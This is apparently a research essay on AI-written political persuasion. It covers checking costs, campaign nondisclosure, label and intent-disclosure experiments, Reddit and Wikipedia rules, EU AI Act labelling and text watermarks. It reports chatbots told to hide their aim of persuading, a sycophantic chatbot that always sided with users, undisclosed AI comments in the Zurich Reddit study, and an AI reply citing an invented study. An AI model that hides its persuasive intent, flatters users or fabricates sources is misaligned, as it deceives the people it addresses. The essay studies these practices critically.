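A writer who doesn't care about accuracy only has to produce something plausible, but a checker has to find the right source, read it, compare it with the claim and consider what is missing. If the claim is invented, there may be no source to find, so the checker also has to decide when to stop searching.

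Language models widen this gap because writing with them takes almost no effort. In the 2026 contest, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. At five minutes per claim, a person would need just over three hours to check them all. Checking five at random would take 25 minutes, longer than the conversation.

Grok makes easy checks faster. It can look up a revenue figure in about a minute, but someone still has to open the source and judge whether the claim is misleading. Community Notes is also limited by its reliance on human judgment. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have contributed to an 86 percent increase in the daily number of notes rated helpful, but a note effectively needs at least ten human ratings to appear, and 54 percent of the notes without a verdict have fewer.

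## What campaigns disclose and what disclosure changes

Readers would have less to work out for themselves if everyone who published AI-written arguments said so. American election campaigns almost never do.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI content from 12,977 candidates who ran for US offices, from mayor to senator, between 2023 and 2025. They collected text and images from campaign websites, X accounts and archived emails, and found enough to score about 7,100 candidates. They ran the text through Pangram and counted both its "AI" and "Mixed" labels as detections.

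| Source of text | Samples | Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | Detected as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 12,206 | 536 | 7.5% |
| X posts | 15,714 | 125 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 662 | 3.7% |
| All text | 29,996 | – | 7.6% |

Campaigns seem to be using more AI. The researchers gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1 for how much of its text and images looked AI-made. Among state senate candidates, the average rose from 0.024 in 2023 to 0.055 in 2024 and 0.089 in 2025. The average for US House candidates reached 0.135 in 2025, but only 12 of them ran that year, all in special elections. Few states elect legislators in odd years, so part of the increase may come from comparing different states.

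The researchers searched the website text for AI-related terms and read the matches. They found one disclosure, a statement that the site "contains content created with artificial intelligence", which didn't specify which content. By comparison, Pangram flagged roughly 900 samples of website text. The researchers also looked at 505 X posts with images that seemed to be AI-generated, and neither the candidates nor the platform had labeled any of them. They could have missed notices on pages they did not collect, but probably too few to change these findings.

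This nondisclosure is mostly legal, because nearly all state laws on AI in elections cover only "materially deceptive" content. Candidates who ran under such laws did not use measurably less AI overall, although federal candidates used slightly less. Spending records also reveal little about AI content. About half of the 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools had no detectable AI content, and most of the tools were for outreach or logistics.

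### How far to trust the 7.6 percent

Pangram flagged 7.6 percent of the text, but the share AI wrote could be higher or lower, since the researchers did not measure Pangram's error rates on campaign text. If it caught 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human text, the usual correction for detector errors gives a true share of 7.4 percent. If it caught the same 90 percent but wrongly flagged 5 percent of human text, the true share would be 3.1 percent. If it caught only 60 percent of AI text and never flagged human text, the true share would be 12.7 percent.

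Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their measures as a lower bound on actual AI use, which is true only if Pangram missed more AI samples than it wrongly flagged human ones. Counting "Mixed" labels makes false positives more likely, as the tests on old admissions essays showed, and many posts on X were shorter than the 100 words Pangram needs for its best results. Scoring campaign text from before ChatGPT would have given a direct estimate of the false positive rate.

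The missing disclosures suggest that campaigns do not routinely disclose their use of AI. If they did, hundreds of samples should have carried a notice, even if AI wrote only 3 percent of the website text.

Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign materials rated the candidates as less authentic and less trustworthy. But disclosure can reduce trust in a candidate without making the argument less persuasive.

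### Labeling a message as AI-written

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested messages much like a fact-dense forum comment. GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words on each of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers asked it to include two pieces of evidence from experts and a quotation in each message, then corrected its factual errors. The message on athletes gives the revenue of college sports and the market value of an average football player.

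In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message about a policy. Some were told it was "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". For others, the label named "a policy expert" instead, and a third group saw no author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, then rated the message's accuracy and how likely they were to share it.

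| Stated author | Average rise in support | Accuracy rating (0–100) | Likelihood of sharing (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for starting views, the AI label changed the message's effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Compared with the human label, it changed the effect by −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80). Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced the effect by 3.13 points compared with the human label (0.46 to 5.80).

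The researchers report that 94.6 percent of the AI-label group and 89.3 percent of the human-label group believed the label. These figures are probably too high, because the check also counted as believers anyone who had not questioned the authorship before being asked. When the researchers excluded participants who failed the check, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, which was close to significant (−3.74 to 0.10). The AI label still made no difference compared with no label, which is the more useful comparison for a forum, where human comments carry no label.

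The label "an expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "ChatGPT wrote this", so a plainer label might have reduced the effect more.

Earlier research was less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled AI-written than when the same arguments were labeled human-written. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after people read the arguments.

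### Disclosing the intent to persuade

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of what the AI was trying to do. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each had a short conversation with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policy issues. The model used Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt from their 2025 experiments, which included an instruction to hide its aim of persuading. Participants knew only that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them.

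The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no disclosure, an AI label, or the same label plus a disclosure of intent. Both disclosures appeared on a card that participants had to view for at least ten seconds and in a banner that stayed on screen during the chat.

| Group | Participants | Banner during the chat | Average change in support (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | None | +12.6 |
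| AI label | 494 | "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot." | +13.1 |
| AI label and intent | 497 | "AI-generated content — this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." | +6.3 |

For the intent group, the card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, disclosed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, and quoted its instructions. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen.

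After adjustment for starting views, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90 percent interval −1.97 to 2.08), so any real effect must have been small. Also disclosing intent reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95 percent interval 4.40 to 9.26). The reduction may be smaller on other issues, because the researchers picked ones on which AI had previously been especially persuasive, but it was similar for the more and less persuadable halves of their list.

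Disclosing intent also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot and the campaign. Participants who saw this disclosure felt 5.0 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale (2.3 to 7.8) than those who saw only the AI label. On seven-point scales, they rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative (0.41 to 0.83) and the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable (0.17 to 0.51). Their support for penalizing the campaign, on a scale that included calling it untrustworthy, was 0.35 points higher (0.20 to 0.51). The AI label alone had no such effects.

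Using the method from the 2025 experiments, the researchers counted 12,681 fact-checkable claims in these conversations, about two per message and nearly three times the earlier rate. The fact-checking model rated 95.7 percent of them accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think a newer model is the most likely reason for the higher density. Disclosing intent halved the effect of the arguments even though they were mostly accurate.

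### Why purpose may matter more than authorship

According to the psychological theory of persuasion knowledge, people who recognize an attempt to persuade them start looking for weaknesses in it. The disclosure "This is trying to persuade you" is a direct cue to do this, whereas "AI wrote this" is a poor one, because a chatbot may just as well be summarizing or explaining.

Participants' answers fit this theory. Those who saw the disclosure of intent were more aware of being persuaded and reported arguing back more in their heads. In the chats, 15.5 percent of them openly disagreed with the model at least once, compared with 7.5 percent of those who saw only the AI label. However, the researchers asked whether participants had argued back in their heads only after they gave their final opinions, so some may have been explaining why they had not changed their minds. Others may have reported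 less change than they felt because they did not want to admit that a chatbot had manipulated them.

A simpler explanation is that participants learned nothing new from the AI label, since 98 percent knew they were talking to a chatbot even without one. But this cannot explain the results of Gallegos and colleagues. Only 31 percent of their unlabeled group thought AI had written the message, so many readers would have learned something new from the label, yet it made no difference to their opinions. Authorship may matter little when an argument relies on evidence, because a revenue figure is equally strong whether a person or an AI wrote it.

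Studies of conspiracy beliefs are mixed on whether authorship matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these dialogues work even when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI, which suggests that this perception may make them somewhat less effective.

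A warning about persuasion that leaves out the details is a better test of the theory. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a general warning before a political conversation with AI. They told these participants that models make mistakes, may present information selectively, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (37 to 60 percent).

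In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50, a difference that could easily be chance. So people may not need to see a chatbot's instructions to become more resistant. But the warning also questioned the AI's accuracy, so this does not prove that awareness of persuasion made people more resistant.

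The 48 percent figure is also less certain than its interval indicates. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change in the control groups' views. The two calculations may weight the experiments differently, but "about half" is only a rough estimate.

An experiment on flattery counts against any general rule that warnings work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" made people trust it less, but they remained about as convinced that they had been right. People probably find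 it easier to argue with a case against their own view than with a compliment. The warning also described the chatbot's habit rather than a purpose, so the result limits the theory without refuting it.

The theory also predicts that disclosing intent will have less effect on a debate forum. Anyone who reads the toll reply can see that its author wants to change someone's mind, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which disclosure added little when the intent was already obvious. It would be more useful to disclose that the transit authority had paid for the comment, or that its author had told a model to defend the toll regardless of the evidence. None of these experiments tested such a notice on a public comment.

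### Distrust of accurate text and trust in unlabeled text

There is good evidence that AI labels make readers doubt accurate text at least a little, as critics worry. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report experiments with 4,976 people in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines, whether they were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. Labeling a headline false had three times the effect. Participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

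Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a similar label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, and half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not affect support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

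The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the penalty among them works out to about 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 among the others. The researchers ran the experiment in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about the technology.

These results don't contradict those of Gallegos and colleagues, because readers can rate a text as less accurate and still be persuaded by it. This is a drawback for a forum, because the label makes honest writers look less reliable but does little to stop dishonest ones from persuading readers.

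Labels could also make readers trust unlabeled text more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which credibility warnings on some items made items without warnings seem more credible. This "implied truth effect" persisted even after researchers explained how the labeling worked. If AI labels had the same effect, a campaign that hid its use of AI would gain credibility when others disclosed theirs.

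The evidence that AI labels have such an effect comes mainly from images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabeled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled images. Altay and Gilardi tested for a similar spillover with headlines and found none.

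Findings about labels on AI-generated images are a poor guide to labels on written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Images may differ from text because a photograph is often the evidence for a claim. Learning that AI made the picture removes that evidence, but a statistic can be correct even if AI wrote the sentence.

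Mixing labeled and unlabeled comments on a forum could still reduce trust in those thought to be AI-written. An older study of Airbnb profiles, also summarized in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, found that people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Gallegos and colleagues showed each participant a single message, so they could not have observed this effect.

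Disclosing intent has a stronger effect on opinion, so it carries a greater risk of undermining accurate arguments. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand tested whether people resisted false claims more than true ones. If a warning halves the effect of both, it makes readers harder to mislead but also less likely to accept accurate information.

It is less clear whether such warnings damage trust in AI generally. Orchinik and Rand found a drop of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could have been due to chance (−2.4 to 0.7). In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, however, making people see a model as politically biased slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots.

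A disclosure of intent also depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. That is feasible for a campaign that runs its own chatbot, but forum moderators cannot inspect the instructions a commenter typed into a private chat.

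## Rules on AI-written comments at Reddit and other platforms

Forum moderators have been writing rules about AI text since soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but they have to enforce those rules without seeing how anyone wrote a comment. On Reddit, the company sets some rules for the whole site, and the volunteers who moderate each community, or subreddit, add and enforce their own.

### What moderators objected to

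Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Between them, the moderators ran more than 100 communities, ranging in size from fewer than ten members to more than 32 million. The researchers sought out communities that restricted AI text, so the interviews don't show what moderators in general thought.

The moderators objected that AI text was badly written, inaccurate and off-topic. They feared it would leave members fewer chances to connect with one another, and some thought it defeated the purpose of their community. They also expected it to make existing kinds of bad behavior more common and harder to deal with.

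The complaint about quality is weaker than it used to be, because some of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest were more accurate than the human persuaders. The complaint about human contact applies however good the models are, because someone who visits a forum to argue with other people loses something even if a machine's reply is correct. A community can therefore have a good reason to ban AI text even when it is accurate. But to enforce the ban, its moderators have to work out whether a person or an AI wrote each comment.

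The moderators in the study looked for "tells" in the writing and in accounts' behavior. This took a lot of time, and they knew the signs were imperfect. Some also used detection software, but none of it was reliable enough to act on without human review. They were careful about accusing anyone and, as the study's title suggests, assumed they were missing a lot of AI-written content.

Lloyd and colleagues did not test the moderators on texts of known origin, so the interviews cannot show how often they were right. Experience may not have helped much, because moderators rarely learn whether a decision was correct. Users send the same angry messages after a removal whether or not they used AI, and nobody reports the AI comments that moderators missed. Moderators who use chatbots for their own writing may be nearly as accurate as the skilled judges in Russell and colleagues' study, but others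 may do no better than ordinary readers. Lloyd and colleagues also cite research in which stereotypes about race and gender biased people's judgments of who had used AI.

An account's history can be better evidence than a single comment, but it has become easier to hide. In January 2025, moderators complained that bot farms were using a new Reddit setting that hides a user's past posts, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising. One moderator proposed limiting the setting to accounts at least a year old. Reddit's own detection systems still have access to the hidden history.

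Even so, some of the moderators thought clear rules had made AI text no worse a problem than other rule-breaking. This is plausible even if they caught few offenders, since many people will follow a rule once they know about it.

### How common the rules are

The best figures on how many subreddits have rules about AI are now old. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024, using a language model, checked against human judgments, to find those about AI. Among the roughly 228,000 subreddits present in both surveys, the share with such a rule more than doubled, but it was still only 1.2 percent in late 2024.

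That figure is low partly because most subreddits publish no rules at all. Of the 99,969 subreddits in the 2024 survey that published rules, 4,251 (about 4.3 percent) had one on AI. Among the largest 1 percent of subreddits, 17 percent had one, so the overall figure greatly understates how likely users of large subreddits are to come across these rules.

Many of the rules have little to do with arguments. Rules about AI images were more common than rules about AI text. Communities about art or celebrities were the most likely to have rules on AI, and support groups were less likely. Communities that explained their rules mostly cited quality and authenticity. In July 2026, Tech Brew reported that many subreddits required users to disclose AI content or banned it, and that nobody had a reliable estimate of how much of Reddit was AI-written.

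r/ChangeMyView barred undisclosed AI content and bots as of April 2025, when Ho reported on the Zurich study that had broken this rule. A ban on undisclosed AI text leaves room for commenters who say that they used it. This fits a debate forum reasonably well, since an argument can be worth answering whoever wrote it, but it depends on people being honest.

An outright ban can also have drawbacks. Lloyd and colleagues' interview study cites research finding that a ban on generative AI reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT was drawing users away from those sites at about the same time, so the ban's effect is harder to isolate. A ban may also affect debate forums differently, because a chatbot can replace a programming forum more easily than it can replace a human opponent.

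### Labels and checks for automated accounts

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that automated accounts would have to carry a label and that Reddit might ask suspicious accounts to prove that a person was behind them.

Developers get the label by registering their software, and Reddit also applies it to accounts it has identified as automated. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions, "Developer Platform App" for software built with Reddit's own tools and "App" for other permitted automation. Reddit labeled what these programs posted until March 31, when it began labeling their accounts instead.

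If a Reddit account shows signs of automation, such as writing or posting unusually fast, its user must confirm that a person is behind it, according to the TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The lightest check is a passkey, a login key on a phone or other device that requires a physical action, such as touching a sensor. Reddit is also considering outside biometric services such as World ID, which can show that someone is a unique person without revealing their name. It wants to use government ID only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia.

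Reddit also plans to treat replies that call an account a bot as a signal, which may count toward a decision to check that account. Someone who answers an argument with "that's ChatGPT" could therefore help trigger a check on their opponent. Users said people might abuse this to target unpopular views, and PPC Land notes that Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards.

Huffman also said that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day. Reddit was already removing accounts on that scale before the new measures, so the figure is not evidence that they work. Evaluating verification would require knowing how many of the accounts Reddit challenged were run by people. That would be hard to establish, because some people would rather leave than verify themselves, and from the outside they look the same as bots that failed.

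### Language models as spam filters and moderators

In July 2026, Reddit said it was using language models to find spam. Its systems check for suspicious signals when someone creates an account, and the models then look for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype", according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. Reddit aims to remove spam before anyone reads it.

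Reddit reports that it catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments and cancels almost two million fake votes a day. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) adds that users saw 20 percent less spam in January to March 2026 than in the previous three months. Social Media Today describes the same 20 percent as a fall from the previous year. Either way, the figure can only include spam that Reddit eventually recognized. If spammers got better at avoiding detection, users could be seeing more spam even though the measured amount fell.

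Social Media Today also reports that false positives fell by more than 40 percent, but Engadget gives "more than 40 percent" as the fall in users' exposure to harmful content, so it is unclear what the figure refers to. If it does refer to false positives, the improvement could be important, depending on the starting rate. Drops from 5 to 2.5 percent and from 0.5 to 0.25 percent would both fit the report, but the first would make a much larger difference to honest users.

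These filters are better suited to detecting a campaign, such as a hundred accounts praising the same product, than a single AI-written reply about the congestion toll pasted into a thread. The single reply doesn't leave the pattern that a campaign does, and it isn't spam in the usual sense.

Reddit's Rules Hub, described in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026), could in principle deal with single comments. It uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule, whereas Reddit's older tool, Automod, mostly matches words and patterns. Moderators write the rules and decide whether the system sends a suspected violation to them, filters it or removes it automatically. Depending on their choice, a comment may disappear without any person having read it.

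By August 2026, Reddit had tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and made it available to new communities. Reddit planned a wider release later that year but said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. r/ChangeMyView is probably one of these, since it has millions of members and a rule about when users may agree with each other.

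The number of communities in a trial shows that moderators were interested, but not that the model's decisions were right. Moderators can test a new rule on old posts before switching it on, and they can read logs of why the system acted. This is useful for a rule against insults, because a moderator can read the flagged posts and see whether they are insulting. For a rule against AI text, the test shows how many posts the system would remove, but the moderator still doesn't know which of them are AI-written.

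### A bot, a paster and an editor

Reddit's sitewide rules are mainly about accounts, while community rules can also cover the text of comments. This difference matters most for people who use AI to write comments but run their accounts themselves.

| Who is commenting | Reddit's sitewide rules | r/ChangeMyView's rule as of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A bot that writes and posts on its own | Require an App label; Reddit may demand verification or remove the account | Bars it, at least without disclosure |
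| A person who pastes in AI text | Permit it without a label | Bars it without disclosure |
| A person who has AI edit their own draft | Permit it without a label | Unclear, unless the forum defines AI content |

Using AI to write posts or comments does not break Reddit's sitewide policies, according to a TechCrunch excerpt on Slashdot. In his announcement, Huffman called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said that Reddit's current concern was whether a person was behind the account. Help Net Security reports that Reddit plans to monitor AI content across the site, which differs from PPC Land's account, but monitoring would not amount to a ban.

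The last row depends on how a community words its rule. In their 2024 survey, Lloyd and colleagues used separate categories for rules about generating content with AI, rules about using AI to edit, assist or enhance, and rules that didn't specify which. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their English could break a rule in the third category without realizing it. The distinction is also hard to enforce, since the comment and its detector score may look the same whether the chatbot wrote the argument or polished it.

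The App label can mislead readers about who wrote a comment. Huffman told users that the label means they are "interacting with a machine, not a person", Social Media Today reports. But a moderator who runs a script for routine chores could get the label even if they type all their own comments, according to PPC Land. Reddit encourages such people to keep a separate account for their software. A person who pastes in every comment from a chatbot gets no label, and readers who know that bots are labeled may assume that people write all the comments on unlabeled accounts themselves.

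Verification has the same weakness. Suppose someone with a ten-year-old account posts the toll reply straight from a chatbot. They would be unlikely to trigger a check. If they did, they could pass by touching the sensor on their phone, because there is a person behind the account. The check would not reveal that a model had written the comment, let alone that the Halvorsen and Pruitt study doesn't exist.

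Some people already expect verification to prove more than it can. In the discussion under Slashdot's story, one reader complained that Reddit users dismiss comments they dislike by calling them AI, and thought it would be handy to reply that you were a "verified human". Verification would prove that a person was behind the account, but not that the person wrote the comment.

A passkey is also weak evidence that different accounts belong to different people, since one person could use it to verify several. The Zurich team had a researcher read every comment before it was posted, so its accounts could probably have passed this kind of check. A service that confirms each user is a unique person would be a bigger obstacle to running dozens of accounts, at least if Reddit allowed only one account per person, but readers still wouldn't know who had written any particular comment.

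### Wikipedia's rule on invented sources

Wikipedia administrators can delete some AI-written articles without the usual discussion. The rule, called G15, applies to pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that no person seems to have properly reviewed, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page by a group of volunteer editors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* presents the rule as a response to the number of such articles. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the cleanup group, called the volume of quickly generated false information an "existential threat" to Wikipedia's ordinary procedures, which involve long discussions.

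Wikipedia administrators can't see whether anyone reviewed an article, so they look for evidence on the page. One kind is leftover chatbot text, such as "Here is your article about". Another, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, is an obviously false or invented source, such as a book or study that doesn't exist or a link to something irrelevant. The guideline's example of an irrelevant source is a paper about a beetle species cited in a computer science article.

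The rule as a whole is about AI, but its test for invented sources targets fabricated detail. An editor applies the test by looking up the sources, not by guessing who wrote the text. An article passes this test if its sources all exist and fit the subject, even if a model wrote every word. A nonexistent source is a serious fault whoever is responsible. According to Wikipedia's page on large language models, made-up references also break the site's requirement that readers be able to verify its content, because readers can't check a source that doesn't exist.

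Mistaking a person's writing for a chatbot's does less harm when an administrator deletes an article for citing an invented source. The source had to be removed whoever invented it, though the rest of the article may have deserved to stay. But a forum moderator who wrongly removes a comment for being AI-written may be removing a comment that had nothing wrong with it.

Wikipedia largely prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles, on the grounds that the results often violate its content policies. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, anyone can undo that person's changes without reviewing them first, according to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. The text can be restored by someone who reviews and revises it, which may include checking that the sources are reliable and support what the article says.

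This procedure shifts the work of checking from the critic to whoever wants to keep the text. The drawback is that accurate additions disappear along with false ones until somebody checks them. That delay is workable for an encyclopedia, but a forum thread may be over by then.

A forum could still adopt the test for invented sources. A moderator could ask for a link to the Halvorsen and Pruitt study and remove the comment if the commenter can't provide one. The same rule would apply to a person who had invented the study, so the moderator would not need to decide whether a machine wrote the comment.

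Such a rule would miss the toll reply's other problems. The reply gave no source for the $900 million figure, so there is no reference to check, and other commenters could avoid the rule the same way. A forum would also have to require sources for figures, and software such as Rules Hub might be able to flag figures that have no link. The claim about traffic deaths would still pass, because the city's release does give the 19 percent figure.

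## The EU's labelling law and watermarks on short text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires the disclosure of some AI-written text. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one for professional purposes. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that drafts articles with it is a deployer.

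Article 50 sets three rules that affect written political argument. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts. Providers must also mark the text their systems generate so that software can read and detect the mark. Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out technical steps that companies can sign up to. In July 2026, the Commission and a board of member states judged the Code adequate for demonstrating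 compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another firm, Paul Weiss, reports that around 190 organizations had signed by the end of that month. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance to regulators in some other way.

Most of Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. By February 2, 2027, companies that signed the Code must make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn.

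### Which texts need a label

The Commission interprets "informing the public" broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, which excludes private messages and small closed groups. It informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, facts or opinions. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and the environment. The congestion toll reply would meet all three tests if it were posted on a public forum.

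Deployers can leave out the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, and the review must include fact-checking. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system check the text is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. Readers should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

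This exception makes accuracy matter in a law that is otherwise about authorship. If deployers follow it, someone has checked the facts in any AI-written article they publish without a label. But a label does not mean that a text is false. Bontcheva and colleagues state that labels are meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a review took place. Deployers who sign the Code must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and document how they organize reviews, but they do not have to record the review of each text, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Even a genuine review might miss a claim that is true but misleading, such as the toll reply's figure on traffic deaths.

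### Five posters

Suppose a city in the EU has a similar toll, and five people there each post an AI-written reply like the one about New York.

| Poster | Is a disclosure required? |
|---|---|
| A private citizen | No, because the use is personal and non-professional |
| A campaign employee, as part of the job | Yes, unless the campaign properly reviews the reply and takes editorial responsibility |
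| An autonomous account | Yes, the account must identify itself as AI |
| A newspaper | No, if an editor has checked the reply and the paper takes responsibility |
| A think tank that reviews its drafts | No, if the review includes fact-checking and the think tank takes responsibility |

Two parts of the Act exempt private citizens. Its definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10) separately frees them from deployers' duties. The European Commission gives the example of people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The same reasoning exempts a private citizen who posts an AI-written comment on a forum. The chatbot's provider must still mark its output, but the citizen doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote the comment.

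The exemption does not cover everyone who posts under their own name. Someone who regularly earns money from a political blog is acting professionally. Even a volunteer who posts on a campaign's behalf and under its authority would probably come under the campaign's duties.

When the campaign employee posts the reply for work, the campaign is the deployer, so the employee has no separate duty. If the employee posts it from home purely as a resident annoyed about the toll, the exemption for personal use should apply, even though other readers would see no difference between the two comments. A campaign that hires an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, but the agency may be.

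The first duty for an autonomous account falls on the provider. The guidelines include AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI, and require AI agents to reveal whom they act for. An organization that runs such an account is also a deployer and must label its text on matters of public interest if nobody reviews it. A hobbyist who runs a ready-made bot is exempt as a deployer, but one who builds a bot may count as its provider, and the personal exemption doesn't cover providers.

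The duty to identify a bot does not apply when someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a thread by hand, because a person, not the system, passes the text on. For this to hold, the person must properly review the replies and send them as the main participant in the conversation, not merely be able to step in.

A repeat of the University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView might be exempt from these duties for another reason. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell AI from humans in spoken conversation. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply, so the exclusion would not settle the forum moderators' objections.

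The newspaper can rely on its existing editorial process, but if it publishes an AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision that no editor has checked, it must label the summary. The think tank resembles another example in the guidelines, an academic blog that is peer reviewed internally and has a research center taking responsibility for it. But if the think tank published the Halvorsen and Pruitt study, it would struggle to show that anyone had checked the facts.

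The forum has no labeling duty under Article 50 if it only hosts what others write. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. Very large platforms also have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess risks to elections and public debate.

### How a text watermark works

An image file or a Word document can carry metadata, which is information about the file stored alongside its content. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a comment box, the metadata isn't copied with it. The Code therefore requires both metadata and a watermark for most content, but only a watermark for plain text.

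University of Maryland researchers published a common watermark design in 2023. Before the model writes each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to select a subset of the vocabulary, then makes the words in that subset slightly more probable. After "The toll has", for example, "reduced", "cut" and "lowered" might be about equally probable. If "cut" is in the subset, the model becomes a little more likely to write it. The subset keeps changing, so readers don't see the same words recurring unusually often.

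A detector with the key can work out which words were favored at each position and count how many of them appear in the text. Unlike the detectors that measure predictability or learn from labeled examples, it looks for a pattern that someone put there on purpose. It compares the count with chance:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

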